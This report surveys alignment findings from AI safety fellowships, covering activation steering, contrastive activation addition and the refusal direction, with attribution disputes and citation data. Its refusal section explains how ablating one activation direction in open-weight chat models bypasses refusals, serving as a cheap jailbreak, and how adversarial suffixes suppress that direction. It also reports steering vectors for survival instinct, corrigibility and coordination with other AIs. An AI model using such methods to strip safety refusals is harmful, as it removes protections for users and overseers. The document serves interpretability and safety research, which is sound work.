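# Influential AI Alignment Results That Came Out of Safety Fellowships

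## What are AI safety fellowships, and when does a result count as theirs?

An AI safety fellowship is a research program, usually a few months long, in which people new to the field work full time on a project under an experienced researcher who mentors them. Most projects are in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. A fellowship is a much smaller commitment than a doctorate, and applicants often don't need to have published before.

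This report covers five of the best-known alignment findings that came out of such projects. Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal state while it runs. The refusal direction is a single direction in the space of these internal states on which a chat model's refusals seem to depend. The reversal curse means that models trained on "A is B" fail to answer questions that start from B. The team that found it also studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from its training that the prompt never mentions. Persona vectors are similar directions for character traits. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers.

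Two programs stand behind these results: MATS, and the Anthropic Fellows Program. A third, SPAR, had a part in one of them.

### How the programs work

MATS, which formerly stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is an independent nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its fellows were formerly called scholars. Applicants must be at least 18, but they can come from any background and don't need previous work on AI safety. They first apply to tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who get through then apply to streams within a track, each a research agenda led by one or more mentors. Depending on the stream, they may have to do interviews, coding tests or a writing sample. MATS compares this stage to applying to PhD supervisors. The comparison is apt because choosing a mentor also means choosing, within limits, a question to work on.

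The main program now lasts 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan the project and get unstuck. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. Some then continue on a funded extension.

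The MATS cohorts relevant to the five cases were small. The winter 2022-23 cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, including researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and spent six weeks online and two months in Berkeley. According to MATS, the summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, with four weeks of remote training, eight weeks of research in Berkeley and a four-month extension. MATS lists 63 fellows and 20 mentors for winter 2023-24. Each cohort had about three or four fellows per mentor, so a mentor with a clear agenda could run something like a small laboratory group for a season.

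The Anthropic Fellows Program is younger and is run by a single company, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic took applications for a pilot until 20 January 2025. It planned for 10 to 15 fellows to work with its researchers for six months without becoming employees, with project selection and mentor matching in March 2025. The pilot was mainly for mid-career technical people who wanted to move into safety research, though anyone could apply. Anthropic aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author, which bears directly on who gets credit for the results.

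Anthropic now runs the program for four months at a time, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and develop the project with the mentor. Applicants don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or earlier papers. The research questions follow Anthropic's own priorities, whereas MATS draws its mentors from many organisations and takes on whatever agendas they bring. The two programs also overlap somewhat. MATS features a 2025 study of AI agents that exploit flaws in blockchain contracts, which it describes as a joint project with the Anthropic fellows.

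This report includes SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, because research on the refusal direction began there. According to the acknowledgements in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso started the project with Nina Panickssery as their mentor. Arditi then continued it in MATS with another fellow, Aaquib Syed, under Neel Nanda. Panickssery had recently been a MATS fellow herself.

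### The technical ideas

A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable constants called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one text to the next. For each new text, the model computes vectors of numbers, called activations, at every token. A researcher can try to change the model's behaviour by modifying either the weights or the activations.

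Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as a vector representing the token, and every layer adds to it. Arditi and colleagues write each layer's update as two additions. The layer's attention component computes an output from the vectors at this position and earlier ones, and adds it to the residual stream. The MLP then takes that sum as input and adds its own output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

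This design is useful because it is all addition. Anyone with access to the residual stream can add their own vector at some layer, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. It isn't obvious that the result should be anything but noise. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, point out that adding values to loosely chosen memory locations in most ordinary programs would not give sensible results.

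The usual explanation of why it can work in a language model is that concepts correspond to directions. GPT-2-XL, an older model that Turner and colleagues used, has 1,600 numbers in its residual stream at each position, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 1,600-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector *r* of length one. How far an activation *x* extends along *r* is given by their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

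For example, if *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (2, 1), their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so *x* has size 2 along *r*. Adding *r* to *x* raises that size to 3. Subtracting 2*r* from *x* leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has size 0 along *r*, and this removes any information the model stored along that direction. If the size along *r* tracks how strongly the model treats a request as one to refuse, these two operations should strengthen refusal and switch it off, respectively. Whether a real model has such a direction for a given concept is an empirical question, and the name researchers give a direction is their interpretation of what it does.

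Fine-tuning instead changes the weights, by training a finished model a bit further on a smaller dataset that the researcher has chosen. For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made up facts about people who don't exist, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a work called "A Journey Through Time". Each part of their dataset had 30 of these facts and 30 paraphrases of each, for a total of 900 short documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the documents and then asked it questions. Because the people are fictitious, GPT-3 can have learned about them only from the fine-tuning.

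The definition of out-of-context reasoning uses the same kind of set-up. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements, for example that a company called Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, without mentioning Pangolin or German in the prompt. A model that replies in German has combined two facts it saw only in training.

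The experiments a researcher can run on a model depend on who holds its weights. Anyone can download, inspect and modify the trained weights of an open-weight model. Companies sell access to their other models through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. Turner and colleagues note that their method does not work through an ordinary API, because the user must be able to read and alter the activations, so the work on directions needed open models from the start. The work on the reversal curse needed only a company willing to sell fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's API without ever having its weights.

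### Who gets the credit

A result should count as a fellowship's only if the team made the core finding during the fellowship or its extension, and a fellow was a principal author. A principal author is a first or joint first author, or someone who did the central work. These conditions exclude discoveries that alumni make later in their careers and large papers on which a fellow only helped.

The refusal direction fairly clearly counts as a fellowship result. According to the paper's contribution statement, Arditi, a fellow, led the project, discovered that removing a single direction bypasses a model's refusals, and worked out how to build that change into the weights. Obeso ran the first experiments on defeating refusal by adding a vector. Panickssery, a mentor, had proposed looking for a linear refusal direction. How to divide the credit between SPAR and MATS remains open. SPAR's share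 includes a first write-up in 2023 on refusal in one Llama 2 model, which preceded the result across 13 models.

Activation addition, the original form of activation steering, is a much harder case. Its first author is the mentor, Alex Turner. The contribution statement in Turner and colleagues credits him with supplying the concept, managing the team, implementing the core features and finding many of the individual steering vectors. The paper also reports that several striking results came from his first hour with the technique. MATS counts three of the seven authors as fellows. Lisa Thiergart worked on theory and on the position at which to add the vector, David Udell co-wrote the original forum post and produced the qualitative examples, and Ulisse Mini handled infrastructure and ran experiments on further models. These are real contributions, but on a strict reading the core finding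 was Turner's, and MATS gave him a team to develop it with.

Activation steering still belongs among the five because of the follow-up paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, whose first author, Panickssery, did the work as a fellow. This paper is also cited more than the earlier one.

The programs' own records can be unreliable. MATS lists Panickssery's paper under winter 2022-23 on its cohort pages, but elsewhere it says that she took part in summer 2023, with Evan Hubinger as her mentor, and that the paper resulted from that stay. The account of her participation is more specific. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that MATS counts four of the paper's authors as fellows, they did not all attend in the same season, and a paper can appear on only one page.

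It is similarly unclear which MATS cohort produced *The reversal curse*. MATS lists both that paper and *Taken out of context* under summer 2023, and names the same four authors as fellows on each: Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong, Max Kaufmann and Asa Cooper Stickland. But it also presents Cooper Stickland as an alumnus of winter 2022-23, citing the same two papers. Both came out in September 2023, and the group may have started in the winter and continued through the summer. The attribution to MATS is sound in either case. *Taken out of context* has five joint first authors, listed in random order, and four of them are the fellows. Owain Evans, then at Oxford, is the corresponding author of both papers.

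The rule is harder to apply to papers with many laboratory co-authors. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, on the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, many of them from Anthropic, and 757 citations by MATS's count. One of them, second author Meg Tong, was a fellow, but the author list doesn't show whether she did half the work or a tenth of it. *Representation Engineering*, with 924 citations, is easier to rule out because its two fellows are listed tenth and eleventh of 21 authors.

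In the two Anthropic cases, company staff were bound to be co-authors because the program pairs every fellow with company researchers. Anthropic lists subliminal learning among its fellows' projects. Alex Cloud, one of that paper's two lead authors, had been a MATS fellow in winter 2023-24, when, according to MATS, he worked with Turner on a different training method. Arditi had been through both SPAR and MATS before he worked on persona vectors. Under the rule, credit goes to the program where the work took place, which is simple but leaves out whatever Cloud and Arditi had learned in earlier programs.

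The citation counts for the five cases come from MATS's cohort pages, where their entries are dated 17 August 2026. This is probably the day MATS last updated the counts. It can't be a publication date, because MATS's list of research dates the activation addition paper to 20 August 2023.

| Result | Program and cohort | Fellows | Mentors or senior authors | First public version and venue | Citations, August 2026 |
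|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering: activation addition | MATS, winter 2022-23 | Lisa Thiergart, David Udell, Ulisse Mini | Alex Turner | Forum post, May 2023; preprint, August 2023 | 475 |
| Activation steering: contrastive activation addition | MATS, summer 2023 (first author) | Nina Panickssery, Nick Gabrieli, Julian Schulz, Meg Tong | Evan Hubinger | Preprint, December 2023; ACL 2024 | 671 |
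| Refusal direction | SPAR, then MATS (winter 2023-24, judging by the dates) | Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso (SPAR only), Aaquib Syed (MATS only) | Nina Panickssery (SPAR), Neel Nanda (MATS) | Forum post, April 2024; NeurIPS 2024 | – |
| Reversal curse | MATS, winter 2022-23 or summer 2023 | Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong, Max Kaufmann, Asa Cooper Stickland | Owain Evans | Preprint, September 2023; ICLR 2024 | 461 |
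| Out-of-context reasoning | As for the reversal curse | As for the reversal curse | Owain Evans | Preprint, September 2023 | 123 |
| Persona vectors | Anthropic Fellows Program, 2025 | Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi | Jack Lindsey | Preprint, July 2025 | – |
| Subliminal learning | Anthropic Fellows Program, 2025 | Alex Cloud, Minh Le | Samuel Marks, Owain Evans | Preprint, July 2025 | – |

A dash means there is no count from the same source. MATS leaves the refusal paper off its winter 2023-24 page, and the last two projects belong to Anthropic's program. Citation databases differ in what they include, so a count from another source would not be comparable.

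These five are also not the five most cited results that would pass the rule. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, on a method for breaking activations down into understandable parts, has a fellow, Hoagy Cunningham, as its first author. MATS lists it with 1,062 citations, more than twice as many as the reversal curse paper. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, which also has a fellow as first author, has 449, just behind the reversal curse paper. Anyone looking for a common cause of success in the five cases is therefore working from a handful of well-known successes, without the other successes or any of the unsuccessful projects.

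## How does activation steering work, and how reliable is it?

Alex Turner's MATS stream tried steering on a small maze-solving network before it tried a language model. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that takes in a picture of a maze and picks the next move. Turner proposed and supervised the project, and MATS supported Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer. Other researchers had already trained the network by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a trained system competently pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. This behavior also makes the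 network convenient for testing methods of control, since anyone can see which way it is going.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels whose values were high wherever the cheese was. To check this, they replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

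The researchers then set a single activation in one channel to +5.5, and the network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. They couldn't steer it to some places. Moving the cheese itself also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

Their other intervention led directly to the language-model work. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector during a run made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector" made in a similar way drew the network to that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network,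 so it may have changed what the network perceives rather than its goals.

By MATS's count, the maze paper has 22 citations. The language-model paper, which applies the same subtraction to a much more widely used kind of model, has more than twenty times as many.

### What was new about activation addition

Turner and Cloud are only partly right to credit their MATS stream, on the page advertising it, with pioneering steering vectors for large language models. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) had already added what they called steering vectors to the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For each target sentence, they started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until adding it to the model's hidden states made the model write that sentence. When they added the vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12, the output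 matched the target almost perfectly, scoring more than 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap.

Subramani and colleagues also averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant and shop reviews and subtracted the average for 100 negative ones. Adding a multiple of the difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed the output to "the desserts were very tasty". Both the name and the subtraction method existed a year before Turner's team used them.

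Subramani and colleagues had to optimize a separate vector for every sentence, whereas activation addition, the method from Turner's team, takes its vector directly from two ordinary runs of the model. This made the technique fast enough for trial and error, and Turner and colleagues report finding most of their example pairs within minutes. They also note that Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method in 2023 for making models more truthful, so several groups were probably close to the idea.

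### Activation addition step by step

The user chooses a pair of prompts, a layer, and a number called the injection coefficient. With "Love" and "Hate", layer 6 and a coefficient of 5, the procedure for GPT-2-XL is as follows:

1. Run the model on "Love" and record the residual stream as it enters layer 6. Do the same for "Hate". If one prompt has fewer tokens than the other, pad it with spaces.
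2. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position.
3. Multiply the difference by 5.
4. Run the model on the user's own prompt, such as "I hate you because". At layer 6, add the scaled difference to the first few positions, then let the remaining layers run as usual.

If *h* is the residual stream for the user's prompt at the chosen layer and position, *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the activations for the two contrasting prompts, and *c* is the coefficient, then the new value is

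*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per position. If "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1), and multiplying by 5 gives (10, −5). If the user's prompt has (4, 6) at the same position, adding the vector means the later layers receive (14, 1) instead. The "Love" and "Hate" prompts both start with the same beginning-of-text marker, so the difference there is zero, and the vector changes only the next word or two. Attention then carries the change to the rest of the text.

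Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt, more than 90% of the steered texts mentioned weddings at the best layer, compared with about 2% of the unsteered ones.

Adding the "weddings" vector has a different effect from adding the word "weddings" to the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared the two, placing the word before each sentence. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, and divided it by the unmodified model's value. On sentences about weddings, the vector and the word improved predictions about equally, with ratios of 0.875 and 0.890. On other sentences, the vector made almost no difference (0.994), while the word made predictions clearly worse (1.132).

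Results on practical tasks were more modest. On prompts that models tend to continue with toxic text, steering reduced the average toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, and that of Llama 3 from 0.114 to 0.108. Steering was better at changing the tone of film reviews. It raised the share of negative reviews that Llama 3 continued positively from 42% to 67%. Continuing positive reviews negatively was harder, with the share rising from 14% to 27%. Steering also made the text less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how hard text is for another model to predict, was more than twice as high for OPT's steered reviews as for its unsteered ones.

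Some vectors failed. In one example, using "Love" with a blank instead of "Hate" did not change the insults, and a wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced gibberish. The team wrote in the original forum post that they had searched for an hour without finding a vector that made the model speak French. Each published example is the best of three outputs, and the team left out one of its 12 chosen vectors because the outputs were unimpressive. The examples therefore show that steering can work, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

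### Contrastive activation addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried to make activation addition more reliable, since they thought it worked inconsistently across behaviours and prompts. A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one, and the vector captures all of those differences. They therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs, each made of two prompts that differ by only one letter.

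Each pair starts from a question with two possible answers. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A consents and answer B doesn't, and consenting counts as corrigible, meaning willing to let people modify it. The researchers run the model on the question followed by "A", then on the same question followed by "B", and record the activations at the letter. For *N* questions, the steering vector at a given layer is the difference in means:

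*v* = (1/*N*) × the sum over all questions of [*a*(question, matching answer) − *a*(question, opposite answer)]

Here *a* is the activation at the answer letter, and the matching answer is the one that exhibits the behaviour. If three questions give the differences (2, −1), (2, 3) and (2, −2), their average is (2, 0). Averaging keeps the first number, which all three share, and cancels the second, which depends on the question. It also cancels the difference between the letters A and B, provided the matching answer is A about as often as B.

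Panickssery and colleagues then add *v*, multiplied by a positive or negative number, at every position after the user's prompt. Activation addition changes only the first few positions. Making a vector takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers tried every layer and found the strongest effects at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. The activations for the two kinds of answer become visibly distinct shortly before these layers, about a third of the way through the model.

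They tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. For the larger model, they also compared the vector with a system prompt, a standing instruction to show the behaviour. The scores below are the average probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour, with multipliers of −1 and +1 at layer 13.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
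|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

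Adding a behaviour's vector raised its score by between 0.08 and 0.28 for six of the seven behaviours, but slightly lowered it for sycophancy. The vector beat the prompt on four behaviours and lost on three. Using both worked best on five, which is the paper's strongest result because it shows that the vector doesn't simply duplicate the prompt's effect.

Multiple-choice questions are an artificial test, so the researchers also had the 7-billion-parameter model write free answers, which GPT-4 rated for how much of the behaviour they contained. The largest effect was on the preference for immediate reward, where adding the vector raised the average rating from 1.65 to 4.38 on a ten-point scale. Corrigibility rose from 2.82 to 4.70. Adding the refusal vector did not change the refusal rating, and the rating for coordination with other AIs rose whether they added or subtracted its vector. These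 ratings don't support Panickssery and colleagues' claim that steering moved all seven behaviours in the intended direction. The researchers also found that larger multipliers made the text worse, which limits how strongly a user can steer the model.

The comparison with fine-tuning was more contentious. In the comments on the forum version of *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, one reader asked how anyone could know that steering went beyond what fine-tuning could do. Another proposed fine-tuning only the layer that receives the vector, using the same data, to see which method changes the behaviour more. The paper includes a partial version of this test, in which the whole 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on the questions that had produced the vectors. When the aim was to increase a behaviour in open-ended answers, fine-tuning alone got higher ratings than steering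 alone on five of the seven behaviours, even though its settings had not been optimised. Steering did better on the preference for immediate reward and on sycophancy, where the vector made open-ended answers more sycophantic but training the model to pick sycophantic answers did not.

Steering caused a small but not always negligible loss of general ability. Panickssery and colleagues took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and gave each question two possible answers. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. With steering, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. Random guessing would score 0.5, so subtracting the hallucination vector, the worst case, removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. In most other cases, the score changed by less than 0.05.

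### How well does it hold up?

An average rise of 0.26 in corrigibility over 50 questions might come from a moderate effect on every question, or from a strong effect on some questions and none on the rest. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that the effect of a single vector varied widely between inputs. For several concepts, the vector also failed to generalise when they changed the prompt in reasonable ways. These findings matter more for safety than the average does, because a developer who wanted steering as a safeguard would need it to work on unusual inputs.

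Part of the variation follows from the formula. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that contrastive activation addition doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. If one prompt produces activations of size 1 along the steering direction and another produces size 4, adding 3 leaves them at 4 and 7, so the same multiplier can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for the other. A natural remedy is to remove the existing component along that direction, then set it to a fixed size.

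Results also differ from model to model. *Steering off Course*, by Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, compared with only a handful of models in the original studies, and found substantial variation. It did not test contrastive activation addition, but one of its three methods, function vectors, is closely related. The variation suggests that a steering-vector method tested on Llama 2 may not work on other models.

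Prompting has proved harder to beat than it looked in 2023. On AxBench, a large 2025 steering benchmark, methods that intervene on activations consistently did worse than both prompting and fine-tuning. Turner ran into the same problem at Google DeepMind, where he and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors for Gemini models. They optimized the vectors, giving up the simplicity of activation addition in the hope of a stronger effect. In the first version of Gemini 1.5, the vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by more than 10% and mostly preserved the models' abilities. With the second version, prompting improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and the project ended.

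Turner and Kurzeja called their result "largely negative" and doubted whether TruthfulQA measures truthfulness. Coming from the technique's inventor, this is strong evidence that steering has no general advantage over a good prompt. It also suggests that steering looked better in 2023 partly because models were worse at following instructions.

Larger models may also be harder to steer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal experiment that built vectors from contrasting "owl" and "hawk" examples and asked models what type of bird a caracara is. Steering could make small models answer "owl", but larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The experiment tested only one fact and used five simple coding questions to measure the damage. A specific false fact may also be unusually hard to steer toward, although Turner's team had steered GPT-2-XL to write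 as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering* (Bao, 2026), the most informative comparison from that year, supports the same conclusion. It tested whether methods could both make a model refuse and stop it from refusing. The table below gives scores out of 100 for three of the methods, first for causing refusal and then for suppressing it. RePS and CDAS both train their interventions, and CDAS is Bao's own method.

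| Model | Difference in means | RePS | CDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 98 / 23 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 30 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99 / 16 | 100 / 80 | 100 / 91 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 83 / 6 | 100 / 75 | 100 / 84 |

Difference in means easily causes refusal but hardly suppresses it, much as the cheese vector worked in only one direction. It also does worst on the largest model. RePS and CDAS suppress refusal far better on both Llama models, so size alone doesn't make a model impossible to steer. Bao has an interest in CDAS succeeding, so CDAS's lead over RePS on these two models should be treated with some caution, but the gap between difference in means and either trained method is too large for that interest to explain. It is unclear whether the weakness lies in the direction itself or in how the method applies it, because Arditi and colleagues got past refusal by removing a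 direction completely.

### Replies and current uses

Steering might work on models that would ignore a prompt. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that telling a deceptive model to be honest might achieve nothing, while a vector acts on the model's computation whether or not it would follow the instruction. The comparisons with prompting don't test this claim, because they used models trained to follow instructions. The post also points out that if a model misbehaves only on a few inputs that nobody knows in advance, researchers can't collect the pairs of good and bad examples that the contrastive method averages over. It proposes optimizing a vector on a single example instead.

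Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* argues that adding a scaled vector works when a concept lies on a straight line in activation space, but that other concepts need a curved path. The days of the week could be one example, since they form a circle and a constant push in one direction would soon leave it. This could explain why some steering vectors work well and others make the text incoherent. But to steer along a curve, a user would first have to map the concept's shape, which takes much more work than running the model on two prompts.

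Turner and Kurzeja remained hopeful about conditional steering, which applies a trained vector only when it is needed. That would at least avoid side effects the rest of the time.

In practice, steering is best established as a research tool, where it can test whether a correlation is causal. For example, activations along some direction may be larger when a model flatters its user. If adding the direction makes the model flatter more, the direction has a causal role, at least in the contexts tested. The vectors can also help detect a behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues compared the refusal vector with the activations at each word of a reply and found that the activations aligned with it at phrases such as "I cannot help" and pointed the other way at words describing the forbidden act. They also suggested using steering to look for hidden faults, reasoning that a bad behaviour brought out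 by a little steering may also appear in ordinary use.

Researchers are still trying to turn steering into a safeguard. *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering* proposes steering as a correction that developers can apply while a model runs, no matter what caused the misalignment. The work on persona vectors also applies steering during fine-tuning to prevent a trait from developing.

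## Is refusal in language models controlled by a single direction?

Contrastive activation addition had failed to make Llama 2 refuse more in open-ended answers. A few months later, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and their colleagues got a much larger effect on refusal, although they hadn't set out to steer models.

### From a circuit to a direction

The team worked in Neel Nanda's stream of the winter 2023-24 MATS cohort, with Wes Gurnee as a second supervisor. They announced the result in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), about two months before the paper came out.

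The team first tried to find the "refusal circuit", the attention heads and neurons that together turn a harmful request into a refusal. The usual way to look for a circuit is to replace one component's activations with those from a different prompt and see whether the output changes, much as the maze researchers swapped in channels from another maze. The team found a rough outline of a circuit this way but learned little about how refusal works.

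Arditi then came up with a fallback that used some of his partial results. The team stopped asking which components take part in refusal and asked instead whether many different harmful requests all produce the same intermediate signal in the residual stream. They hypothesized that once this signal is present, the model writes in a sort of "should refuse" mode, whatever the request was about.

### Why two tests are better than one

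The team computed a candidate for the signal by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, just before it begins its answer. After a certain layer, this difference lines up with the direction along which the activations vary most, and that direction alone separates the two groups.

The separation doesn't show that the direction affects refusal, because a model may represent many features of a harmful request that have no effect on its answer. If the hypothesis is right, erasing the direction should prevent refusal and adding it should cause refusal. The team tested both predictions with the same direction.

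The team erased the direction using the subtraction worked through earlier, which they call directional ablation. They applied it throughout the model so that no layer could restore the signal.

For the opposite test, described in the forum post, the team set a harmless request's size along the direction to the average for harmful requests. If harmful requests average 5 and a request for a list of books has size 1, the team raises it to 5. A general worry about steering is that a hard enough push in any direction might make a model behave oddly. This method partly addresses that worry because it pushes only as far as the model's own activations go on harmful requests.

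Either test alone would leave an alternative explanation. Removing a direction might stop refusals only because it damaged the model so badly that it can't do much of anything, and adding one might cause refusals through a route the model never normally uses. It is much harder to explain both results this way, particularly if the model stays coherent and keeps its other abilities. That's why the two results together support a causal claim, and why Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

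However, the tests can't establish that there is only one such direction. Refusal could require several directions, in which case removing any one of them would stop it.

### Results and exceptions

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that passed both tests in each of 13 open-weight chat models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They also covered two broad approaches to safety training, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's training method.

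The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the direction, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because this can miss refusals that are worded unusually, they also had a separate model judge whether each answer was harmful.

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This made-up safety reason raises the question of whether the direction represents refusal or danger. Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" to describe what it does, and say that it could represent "harm" or "danger" or have no simple meaning.

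Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on a set of school mathematics problems. In two of the 13 models, Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, at least one score changed by more than chance would explain.

TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was a more consistent exception. Scores dropped by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to what models refuse. Some of the drop probably came from an imprecise direction, though, because Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found directions that reduced the loss by 40% on average.

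Llama 2 was the most important exception to the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Without a system prompt, removing the direction made the 7-billion-parameter version comply with 79.9% of 159 harmful requests, but with the model's default system prompt, the figure was only 22.6%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen models showed no such gap. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety rules, but further analysis suggested that the wording alone didn't account for the difference. With that prompt, Llama 2 could still resist most of these requests after the direction was removed, so the direction wasn't necessary for all of its refusals.

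The researchers also used the direction to study a known attack, in which someone appends a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request and the model complies. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The researchers tested only one such string on one small model, but the result suggests a plausible mechanism for an attack that had been hard to explain.

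The finding also works as a jailbreak, since anyone who holds a model's weights can use it to switch off most refusals cheaply.

### The credit dispute

Soon after the forum post appeared, someone commenting on behalf of Andy Zou, first author of *Representation Engineering*, claimed that section 6.2 of that paper "shows exactly this". The commenter also pointed to a demonstration in the paper's code repository, in which adding a "harmlessness" direction led a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. If the claim was right, the team had repeated a published result without citing it.

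The team replied that they had read section 6.2 carefully before writing and concluded that their findings were different. They admitted that leaving out the citation was their fault and called the request for one reasonable. They also complained that the request had been added to the comment after they answered, which made their first reply look like a refusal to cite when it was a defence against the charge of duplication. On 28 April 2024 they added a related-work section to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* to separate what was new from what was already known.

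According to that section, Zou and colleagues extracted "harmfulness" directions from pairs of harmful and harmless instructions in one model, Vicuna 13B. Adding such a direction raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. The team acknowledged that this overlaps significantly with their own test of adding a direction, but noted that section 6.2 contains no results on bypassing refusal. They also credited Belrose and colleagues, who in 2023 erased concepts such as parts of speech from every layer of a model.

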